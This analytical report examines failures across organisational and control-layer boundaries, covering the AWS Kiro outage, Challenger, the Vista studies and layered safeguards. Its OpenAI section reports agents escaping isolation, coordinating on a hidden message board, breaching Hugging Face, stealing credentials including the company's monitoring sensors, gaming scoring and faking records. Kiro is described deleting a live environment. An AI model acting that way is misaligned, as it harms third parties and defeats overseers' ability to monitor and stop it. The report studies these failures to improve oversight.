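If the newspaper's account is right, each layer could have worked as its owner intended. The identity layer accepted a valid role used by an engineer entitled to it. The policy layer allowed the deletion because the role permitted it. The orchestration layer, here Kiro's own software, followed its user's settings and carried out a plan that would plausibly complete the task. A log that recorded only the role would have attributed the deletion to the engineer, but nobody has described what AWS's logs contained.

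Amazon's account points to a simpler fault. If an administrator gave the role the wrong permissions by mistake, the policy layer was broken, and its owner could have found the error alone by comparing the role with its specification. That would not be a seam failure, just as a refund limit mistyped as $2,000 would not be.

The right reading depends on who expected the role to be narrower. Its administrators may have expected that and made a mistake. Or they may have chosen broad permissions for human engineers, and the people who brought in Kiro assumed these were narrow enough for an agent. In that case, each group made a defensible choice, and the danger came from the combination. Amazon has not explained the phrase. No published record shows which Amazon team owned the role, the approval rule or Kiro's settings, and one team may have owned all three.

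### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon's strongest argument is that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand or with an ordinary script. This is true, and a narrower role would have prevented the damage in all three cases. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that such access should require peer review, "AI or not".

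But Amazon's argument shows only that a person could have done the same thing. To call the agent's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would also have to show that a person using that role was about as likely to do it. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it looked. "User error" could also refer to a mistake by the person who configured the role or by the engineer who let Kiro work under it.

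"AI error" doesn't fully explain the outage either. Deleting an environment and rebuilding it is a normal way to repair a test system, and is often quicker than finding the fault. Nobody has published what information Kiro had about this environment, including whether it was told that customers depended on the service. A more cautious agent might have asked before deleting it. But a company that relies on the agent's caution has no protection when that caution fails, and the role's permissions would have allowed other bad plans too.

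A seam account places the fault in the combination of the role and Kiro. The role was tolerable when a person chose each command and a colleague checked the dangerous ones, and so was Kiro when it had narrow permissions or a user who read its requests. This resembles the "asynchronous evolution" that Leveson and colleagues saw in the mismatched radios over Iraq. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 and pressed employees to use it, so by December an agent was probably taking many more of the actions under engineers' roles. No account of the outage mentions a review of the roles in light of this change.

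Amazon's response gives this reading some support. Beyond correcting one role, the company added peer review and, according to The Decoder, staff training. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with the claim of simple user error, though companies often add a second check after purely human mistakes. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access, so it is unclear how much the new review protects against an agent. A colleague who approves an engineer's access has not approved each deletion an agent later makes with it.

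### The separate identities AWS announced in December 2026

AWS was already selling controls for its customers' agents when the outage happened. AgentCore, its service for running agents, had been generally available since October 2025 and included identity and authorization controls, according to S&P Global (2026). In the month of the outage, AWS added rules, enforced outside the agent's own code, that block unauthorized actions (Amazon, *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). These products were for agents that customers built on AWS, and nothing published shows whether Amazon could have applied them to Kiro when it was using an engineer's role.

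A year later, at its annual conference, AWS announced a preview of IAM for Agents, which gives agents separate identities (IAM is AWS's system for managing access). Each agent gets its own short-lived credential instead of a role it shares with others. 林 (2026) explains in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS compares the agent's running environment with a template before issuing a credential. One type of credential lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. The preview is free and supports three services, all in AWS's cloud.

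Many coding agents run on engineers' laptops rather than in those services. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) demonstrates a tool for laptops that uses another new AWS feature. The tool looks for the labels that coding agents normally leave when they start a program. It then uses a check built into Apple's latest Mac software to prove that this information came from an unaltered copy of the tool. The AWS log entry names the engineer, the agent and the agent's session. An administrator could also write a rule that lets an engineer open a file but blocks the engineer's agent from opening it. Steele warns that an agent trying to hide could remove the labels, and he describes the method as a way to improve operations more than security. He also says that AI wrote all the code and that he has not reviewed it closely.

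A separate identity doesn't by itself give an agent narrower permissions. AWS's WorkSpaces for AI agents, which lets agents operate office software on a virtual desktop, can log an agent in on an employee's behalf. The agent then has the employee's existing permissions, and the record names both of them (최, 2026, *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*). That record would help an investigator, but it wouldn't stop a deletion that the employee's permissions allowed. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* makes the same point about broad roles and quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro would have met that standard in December 2025, because the engineer it was working for also had too much access.

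Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in AWS's identity group, offered a rule at the conference that sounds stricter: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). Kiro did not break this rule, because it had not picked its permissions. Two other AWS employees, Brigette Bucke and Marc Cressall, had proposed a more useful test in October. *AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw* (2026) quotes their advice to ask what the check is at each point where an agent passes from one stage to the next. If the answer is "the model decides", they call it uncontrolled delegation. By the newspaper's account, the model made that decision when Kiro went from repairing an environment to deleting it.

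AWS Greenlight, also in preview since December 1, 2026, is closer to a check of this kind. Companies write rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into formal logic and enforces them outside the model. AWS says it can prove mathematically that an agent will stay within the rules, so a company needs to test each rule only once, according to Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). In an example from CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026), a customer persuades an agent to give a $201 refund, and Greenlight blocks it because the limit is $200.

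These are a vendor's claims about a product that had been in preview for only a few days. Proving that an agent obeys a rule also doesn't show that the rule is right. A limit of $200 per refund would still have let the shop's agent pay $180 twice. To prevent an outage like the one in December 2025, somebody would have to write a rule against deleting production environments without a second person's approval, and the system would need an accurate list of those environments.

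## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not reach the people deciding

Anyone a company authorizes to stop an agent also needs to know what the agent is doing. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known study of how an organization can fail to pass on such knowledge. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, about six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents doing things the company had not allowed.

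### The Challenger launch and structural secrecy

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint, but they stiffened in the cold, and no shuttle had launched on a colder day. Engineers had known since 1981 that gas sometimes damaged the rings.

NASA reviewed every flight at four levels. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, presented their evidence first. Reviews followed at the NASA center that managed the boosters, then among the managers of the whole shuttle program, and finally at headquarters. At the lowest level, people argued over test results for a single part. Each higher review covered more of the shuttle in less time, so presenters cut the detail. A long technical argument about the rings could reach headquarters as a few lines saying that the risk was acceptable.

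The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying if the rings were colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. After NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew the advice. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

Vaughan explains this as structural secrecy, in which specialization, summaries and reporting rules kept the evidence from people who needed it. In her reading, the booster managers followed the reporting rules, which did not require them to pass on an argument they had settled at their own level. This differs from concealment, in which someone knows that a fact matters and holds it back.

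Her better-known phrase, "normalization of deviance", describes how the people who had evidence of the problem came to live with it. The booster engineers and managers saw unexpected damage to the rings, analyzed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe flight then became a reason to accept the next case of damage. Nobody above them intervened, which she attributes to structural secrecy.

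Other writers think the managers knowingly took the risk. NASA had an ambitious schedule to keep, and a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Perrow thought Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for a matter of culture. The presidential commission found that the August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters on the rings was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. Vaughan can answer that the same briefing concluded it was safe to keep flying, and that managers who expected the rings to fail had nothing to gain by launching. The managers could still have taken a risk whose odds they preferred not to examine.

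### Who knew what at OpenAI

OpenAI tests how well its new models can hack to learn what safeguards they need. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, agents have to find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could reach a shared store of software packages, and many used the same login.

Almost everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on August 26. In mid-May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. They used the login OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw. OpenAI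 had not enabled communication between agents for many of these runs, but the store would save a file from anyone with a valid login.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whom it told or what it decided.

On June 27 a security monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

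The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on July 4. While repairing it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took the store offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. A rebuilt store was running by early on July 6, and the rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

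Evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents then escaped their isolation through previously unknown software flaws, and by July 8 they were online and had a new message board. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, and over the next two days they took credentials and four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led responders to ExploitGym, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found one on July 20, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store, so each company had held part of the evidence. Forlini (2026), in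 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week, though it was nine days counting from the first break-in.

OpenAI seldom says how its staff classified what they saw, so the fourth column of this table is partly an inference from their actions.

| Date | Team | What it saw | What kind of problem it took this for | What it decided |
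|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | An agent using the message board, and unauthorized internet access | Not published | Not published |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Network scanning, traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Apparently a side effect of a hacking test | The run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | A failed service that someone had taken over | A security breach of one service | Rebuild the service and block the known weaknesses |
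| July 7 | Not published | A repaired service | Apparently a problem already solved | Resume evaluations |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff who dealt with Hugging Face as a supplier | Hugging Face's public notice | Another company's breach | Ask whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Security responders | Unusual use of credentials, traced to ExploitGym | Unexpected agent behavior inside OpenAI | Stop the active runs |
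| July 20 | Security responders | Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | The same incident that Hugging Face had disclosed | Tell Hugging Face and block ExploitGym completely |

Even on July 19, responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the 12:03 alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but six days later it found another version still running.

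### Singh's argument about partial views

Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the evidence was hard to combine because each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behavior, a security system could detect suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the package store could see a faulty service. Hugging Face saw an intruder. Each problem suggested a different response, such as adjusting the test, replacing a credential or rebuilding a server, and none of these required anyone to ask whether the evaluation as a whole was still under control.

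Singh mostly describes what each group could have seen, because OpenAI has published little about what its staff thought. His argument fits some decisions better than others. It fits the July 17 decision very well, when OpenAI treated its own agents' attack as a supplier's security problem. It also fits the repair of July 5 and 6, which dealt with a compromised service but did not address what the agents had been telling each other. OpenAI similarly says in its own report that such behavior does not always fit the usual safety or security categories and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

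Singh's argument that the information was scattered fits June 27 less well. The responders started with a network alert and connected it to a particular evaluation, the agents running in it and the message board. They had put together most of the information, and they still let the run continue. Singh does address the decisions to continue, saying they require scrutiny of how staff interpreted the warnings and what grounds they had for going on.

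He also draws on Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Restarting a repaired service can look like a return to normal, so the repair becomes the reason to continue, and nobody considers what the earlier failure implies for the rest of the test. This plausibly describes July 7, but it differs somewhat from what Vaughan found at NASA, where largely the same group of people accepted damage to the rings over several years and could cite their own earlier decisions. At OpenAI, only ten days separated the June decision from the restart. The leaders of the July repair apparently did not know about the board that the June responders had found, so they probably weren't treating the June decision as a precedent.

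Normalization may have happened more slowly, as staff got used to models cheating. AI developers have long dealt with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a method its trainers did not intend. OpenAI calls it a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Staff who had seen many harmless shortcuts might have taken a message board for another harmless shortcut. Nobody has published evidence that the on-call staff reasoned this way.

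Structural secrecy describes the July repair better. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, and there is no sign that anyone hid the finding. But it got lost differently than at NASA, where the evidence on the O-rings lost detail at each formal review as it moved up. OpenAI has described no comparable review, and the June finding seems to have stayed with the people who handled that alert. OpenAI hasn't said whether they wrote it down somewhere the July team could have looked. If they did, the problem was a missing link between two incident records, which is much easier to fix than a chain of command.

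### Weak isolation, training and missing monitors

If the isolation had worked, missing the warnings would have done little harm outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it had tested the isolation and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws, which reasonably defends its confidence in early May. But by the end of the month, a team had seen agents on the internet, which was direct evidence that the isolation did not work. In July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, and agents were online again within about a day.

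Isolation has also failed at other companies. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Since these companies are structured differently from OpenAI, this suggests that OpenAI's internal communication cannot be the whole explanation. It doesn't show whether staff at those companies also missed warnings.

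Training helps explain the agents' behavior. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that models had been rewarded after getting answers by unintended methods. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, gained access to the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward. Over one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for such openings, and serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

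The test made this worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also allowed the agents far more reasoning than its customers get, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board. Many had already found a way to produce the expected answers but judged that the scoring system might detect the cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check for it, so their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

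OpenAI says that the main model trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. If the team that noticed this in late May had been able to get the training runs paused, OpenAI might have had a less dangerous model to test in July. The earliest warning may therefore have been the most valuable, but less is known about it than about the later ones.

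OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. Before the incident, it used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations, where they might have caught the agents. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent a fair test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads and reports would not.

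OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident and then tested them on it. The security staff had also already received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and correctly identified its source. A second alert would have helped only if the people who received it had reached a different conclusion.

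### Misjudgment by people who had the facts

The June decision may simply have been a mistake. The responders knew that agents in supposedly separate runs were communicating and using a shared service to reach other systems, and advised that the run could continue. Network scanning is expected in a hacking test, so they may have thought the agents were interpreting their assigned job a little too broadly. They may also not have known that agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before. Without knowing the responders' reasons, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the decision was careless or sensible given incomplete evidence.

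The restart is open to a similar criticism. The leaders of the July repair lacked one important fact, but they knew that their team had found signs of a complete takeover of the package store. The remedies included canceling agents' credentials and restricting the requests that agents could make, so the leaders evidently also knew that the agents under test were involved. Those facts gave them good reason to ask what else the agents had reached before letting them back in, whether or not there was a message board.

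Still, knowing the missing fact would have made the repair look less safe. Closing a weakness removes it for every agent, but if agents share discoveries across runs, only one of them has to find the next weakness for all of them to use it. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, after the restart, more than 50 agents posted on the new board within a few hours of its first message, and they soon had a method of cheating that worked for any task. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds were using it within hours.

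Structural secrecy is therefore the best-supported explanation for one part of the failure, the July repair, but it only partly excuses that decision. The June advice looks more like misjudgment. The record for late May is too thin to show whether the team raised no alarm or raised one and got no answer.

This account also depends heavily on OpenAI's word. The statement that leaders did not know about the message board helps those leaders and the company, which faces legal action. Lawyers also took part in the response that the statement comes from. But OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the June decision, which embarrasses it, and a company inventing a story of ignorance would probably have left that out.

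### OpenAI's changes to stopping and restarting

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models use tools in training or evaluation, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The most serious alerts page researchers and security engineers at any hour, and those engineers may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

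In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running, and the alert was true. However, the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and the June alert began as a report of network scanning. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviors that must trigger escalation, and it mentions attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between runs, both of which the June responders had found.

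OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must take part when agents misbehave and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This addresses the right gap, because a person with authority over restarts could have asked on July 7 for every earlier report about the same evaluation. But the technical report lists these measures under "Changes made" while describing most of them in the future tense, saying the protocol "will" establish triggers, define ownership and clarify who decides. Neither document from August names the role that approves a restart. OpenAI has also not published a default for restarting work equivalent to the 30-minute rule, which gives responders a default for stopping it.

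Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to hold that power. It would assess findings from both research and security before allowing work to resume, and could demand changes beyond the repaired service or refuse approval. He also wants a written record of the reasons for each restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, goes partway toward this proposal. It would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. But the July restart was an evaluation, so a requirement limited to training would not have covered it.

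The late-May sighting raises a different problem, because a response plan does nothing until somebody recognizes an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, already listed investigations of serious incidents as a possible source for its risk assessments. Agents had gained unauthorized internet access two days earlier, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone treated that as a serious incident. In September the company began introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That could help a research team that sees something strange and doesn't know which department to tell.

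To make agents easier to stop, OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. It also wants evaluations to end automatically when nobody answers a page. The delays of July 19 and the overlooked copy of the model show the need for these changes. Even someone with the authority to stop an agent can't fully stop it without finding every place where it is running.

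### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked two outside organizations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior. Their report is the best independent evidence about the agents, but it contains very little about the staff. The two organizations sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They looked mostly at July 7 to July 13, a period that began the day evaluations resumed and therefore left out the late-May sighting, the June alert and the July repair.

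The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to studying the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. As Greenblatt explains, it excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators took no payment, did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Contrary to a common account, agents most often said they joined to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it, although some were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for credentials. Some agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, although the fakes the investigators saw were obvious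 tests. OpenAI says that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they would see. The investigators did not get access to the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze much of it. According to Singh, METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite outsiders again had influenced some judgments about drafting and redaction, though METR stood by its main conclusions.

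A court may examine the decisions that the investigators could not. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored obvious signs of agents escaping in the weeks before the attack and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also reports that the state complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The state has not yet proved its allegations. To show that OpenAI knowingly took the risk, the state would need evidence of what the late-May team reported, why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7.

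## What the cases share, where they differ and what larger studies show

In five of the six incidents, one group knew something that could have helped another prevent the failure or end it sooner. Too little is public about the AWS outage to tell whether the same was true there. The shootdown and the Cloudflare outage involved no agents, so the table gives the nearest equivalent layers for them.

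| Incident | Layers involved | What one owner did not know | Who knew | How fast the failure spread | Who noticed first | Evidence about the team boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Identity, policy, orchestration | The F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the zone | The Army and, in part, the AWACS crew | Minutes | Nobody in time | Strong: 137 witnesses and a later audit |
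| Microsoft, 2023 | Identity, policy, logging | The mail developers did not know that the library skipped a check | The library's engineers | Weeks, with no visible fault | The State Department, a customer | Fair, but only from Microsoft |
| Drift, 2025 | Identity, policy, logging | Salesloft could not see its tokens working from unfamiliar addresses | Salesforce and its customers, in their logs | At least ten days, but minutes for one export | Salesforce or Salesloft (each claims it) | Good between companies, poor inside them |
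| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Policy, orchestration | The database engineers apparently did not know that their change could crash the proxy | Nobody knew it all; the proxy's programmers knew the size limit | Worldwide within minutes | An automated test | Inferred from the components |
| AWS, December 2025 | Identity, policy, orchestration | Possibly that the role let an agent delete a live system | Unknown | Unknown; one service in one region | Unknown | None |
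| OpenAI, 2026 | Identity, orchestration, logging | The leaders of the July repair did not know about the message board | The staff who handled the June alert | Weeks from warning to break-in, then hours between agents | An OpenAI team saw the first signs; Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Partial, and almost all from OpenAI |

The evidence about teams is strongest for the shootdown, which long predates AI agents, because an official board questioned the people involved. It is weakest for the AWS outage, which Amazon's agent Kiro may have caused, because Amazon itself decided what to publish.

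Outsiders reported the problem at Microsoft, and Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents. A control that wrongly lets something through causes no error at the company that runs it, so the victim is often the first to notice a problem. Cloudflare's proxy, by contrast, failed by crashing, and a test caught it within minutes.

### A missing check, a missing message and a fast cascade

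Microsoft's mail system lacked a check even though the documentation described it. In the OpenAI repair, a message was missing: one group of responders had found the message board, but the next group's leaders never heard about it. The F-15 pilots also lacked a message, and within a day of the shootdown commanders were adding helicopter times to the flight order. Cloudflare's outage was a cascade in which a bad file reached every machine before anyone could understand it.

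Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Releasing changes in stages would have limited Cloudflare's outage even without any communication between its teams. It would not have helped Microsoft, because the first mail server to skip the check would have worked perfectly for every legitimate user. A message about the database change might have helped Cloudflare, but only if the person who read it had thought of the feature file. At OpenAI, the repair's leaders would not have learned from any automatic check on the rebuilt package store what the agents had been saying to each other.

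The other two incidents are mixed. Most of Drift's customers lacked a check on network addresses, and the warnings came after the theft had ended. The AWS outage may have involved a missing approval, or only a role with the wrong permissions. An investigator who calls all six seam failures knows where to look but still has to find out what went wrong there.

### Larger samples of agent failures

Six chosen cases can't show how common such failures are. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, screened 363 candidates and kept 62 public failures of AI agents, most from 2025 and 2026. They sorted the failures into four layers, which differ from the four in this report: the individual agent's control loop, the interaction between agents, human supervision, and operations, which includes deployment and monitoring. They gave each failure a primary code for the earliest layer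 that could have stopped it, and secondary codes for any other layers that contributed.

The agent's own loop was the primary layer in 52 of the 62 failures (84%), but 51 of the 62 (82%) had at least one secondary code. Of the 52 failures coded first to the agent's loop, 43 (83%) also involved operations. The paper at one point applies that 83% to all the incidents, but the figure is only for these 52.

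Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the coding. It read each source under two differently worded prompts and extracted the features of the failure. Fixed rules turned those features into codes, and the first author settled disagreements. The codes from the two prompts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When GPT-5.6 repeated the coding, agreement with Claude fell to 0.643, and reviewing the differences raised the sample from 50 failures to 62. For the secondary codes, both models named on average only about a sixth (0.173) of the layers that either named for a failure.

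That is a serious weakness because the 82% and 83% both depend on secondary codes. The operations code is also easy to apply because it covers absent monitoring, and better monitoring might have caught almost any failure that became public. The paper supports the modest conclusion that agents' failures usually involve more than the agent. It provides little evidence about teams because its layers are scales of activity, and one team could run all four.

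The same paper reviewed the documentation of 22 products for running agents, but did not test them. Products that filter an agent's inputs and actions mostly covered the individual agent, while monitoring products mostly covered operations. None fully covered the interactions between agents. A company that buys one product of each kind may therefore be left with the gaps between the vendors' specialties.

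Iyer does examine ownership, but with constructed scenarios instead of incidents. In each scenario, a team could score up to two points each for detecting the failure, containing it and passing it to someone responsible. A team that ran agents scored two or less out of six in five scenarios, while a conventional software team and a partly automated one never scored that low. The lowest scores came at the agent team's boundary with other teams.

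In one of these, a team updates its model so that the average output stays the same but individual outputs vary more. The next team's software treats every output as certain and occasionally starts to fail. Neither team's alarms go off, neither owns the problem, and the scenario scores one point out of six. If the next team's software allows for variation, the score rises to three.

Iyer first assumed that nobody owns such connections. When Iyer instead named owners for three kinds of them, all five low scores disappeared without any new alarms. This is largely because the scoring gives no points for escalation when nobody owns a problem. The conventional team also did well partly because Iyer did not score it on failures that only agents can cause. When Iyer applied every scenario to every team, the conventional team had the most low scores. Three experienced engineering managers recognized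 most of the scenarios from their own work, which suggests that the scenarios are realistic but not that they are common.

### Conway's law and the Windows Vista studies

Ordinary software provides better evidence about ownership. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway wrote that organizations produce systems which are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations", an idea now known as Conway's law. Two teams that seldom talk will probably build components that fit together poorly. The law describes a tendency but not how much harm it does.

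Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, looked for that harm in Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. For each of its 3,404 binaries, or program files, they calculated eight measures from records of who had edited the code and where those people stood in the company. Two of the measures were the number of engineers who had worked on the file and the number of those who had since left. Others showed how far down the hierarchy a single manager's staff still accounted for most of the edits, and how many large organizations within the company had each made more than a tenth of them.

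A statistical model then used the eight measures to predict which binaries would be failure-prone in the six months after release. Precision is the share of the model's warnings that were right, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that it found. The researchers compared the result with models built from the usual technical measures:

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
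| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

This study has an advantage over any collection of accidents because it includes the binaries that worked. But it shows only that the measures predict failures, not that they cause them. A component's difficulty may explain both why engineers from many teams work on it and why it fails often. Two of the eight measures, the number of engineers and the number of edits, also don't necessarily reflect team boundaries. All eight improved the prediction, but the comparison tests them together, so we can learn little from the 86% about what divided ownership contributes by itself.

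The number of developers matters a great deal, according to *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird and colleagues, 2009). Bird and colleagues also studied Vista, whose developers worked in 59 buildings across three continents, and asked whether spreading work between sites caused more failures. Binaries developed in several regions failed about 9% more often than those developed in one, but most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for the number of developers. Twenty developers around the world produced about as many failures as twenty at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

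Bird and colleagues concluded that organizational distance matters far more than geographical distance, but they based this on a comparison with the 2008 study and did not measure the two effects together. They also reported that at Microsoft at the time, one developer was clearly in charge of each piece of code from design to maintenance, all sites used the same tools, and engineers on different continents often had the same direct manager. These practices may explain why geographical distance did so little harm, but the study had no comparison group without them.

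The Vista studies suggest that reporting lines and clear ownership deserve more attention than office locations at a company that runs agents. They don't show that putting an agent's four layers under one manager would make it safer. Vista's failures were faults in a finished product, while an agent's controls are live services whose rules, models and suppliers keep changing. The 2009 study also excluded work done by other companies, and the Drift breach began at an outside company. Counts of human edits will mean less at companies where AI tools write much of the code.

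### How much protection four layers give

Companies accept imperfect controls partly because they expect one layer to catch what another misses. Suppose each of four layers misses 5% of bad actions and the misses are independent, so a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the others miss. The chance that all four miss a given bad action is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 160,000.

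Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all four layers at once. That cause accounts for 0.5% of bad actions, so at least 1 in 200 gets through. The remaining misses are independent and coincide for only about four in a million bad actions, which hardly changes the total. About 800 times as many bad actions get through as when all misses are independent, although each layer still catches 95% of bad actions when tested alone.

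| Share of each layer's misses from the common cause | Bad actions that pass all four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 200 |

These percentages are invented, but they show which changes would reduce failures most. In the last row, adding a fifth layer with the same weakness or halving each layer's independent misses would prevent almost no further failures. Halving the probability of the common cause would cut failures to 1 in 400.

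Engineers have made this mistake with aircraft and rockets. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. Its identical backup had already shut down for the same reason.

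An agent's control layers are less independent than jet engines in that each layer uses information from the others. In the invented refund case, letting every support agent share one account weakened both the refund rule and the log. It also meant nobody could cancel one agent's token without cutting off the rest. At OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for the company's own security sensors, so the people who relied on those sensors could no longer treat them as a separate safeguard. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

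A common cause also differs from a cascade. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures that cause others from failures that share an external cause. Cloudflare's bad file caused a cascade, and more barriers between its machines would have contained it. The shared service account is closer to a common cause, and barriers between layers would not help if every layer relied on the same account.

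### When more safeguards reduce safety

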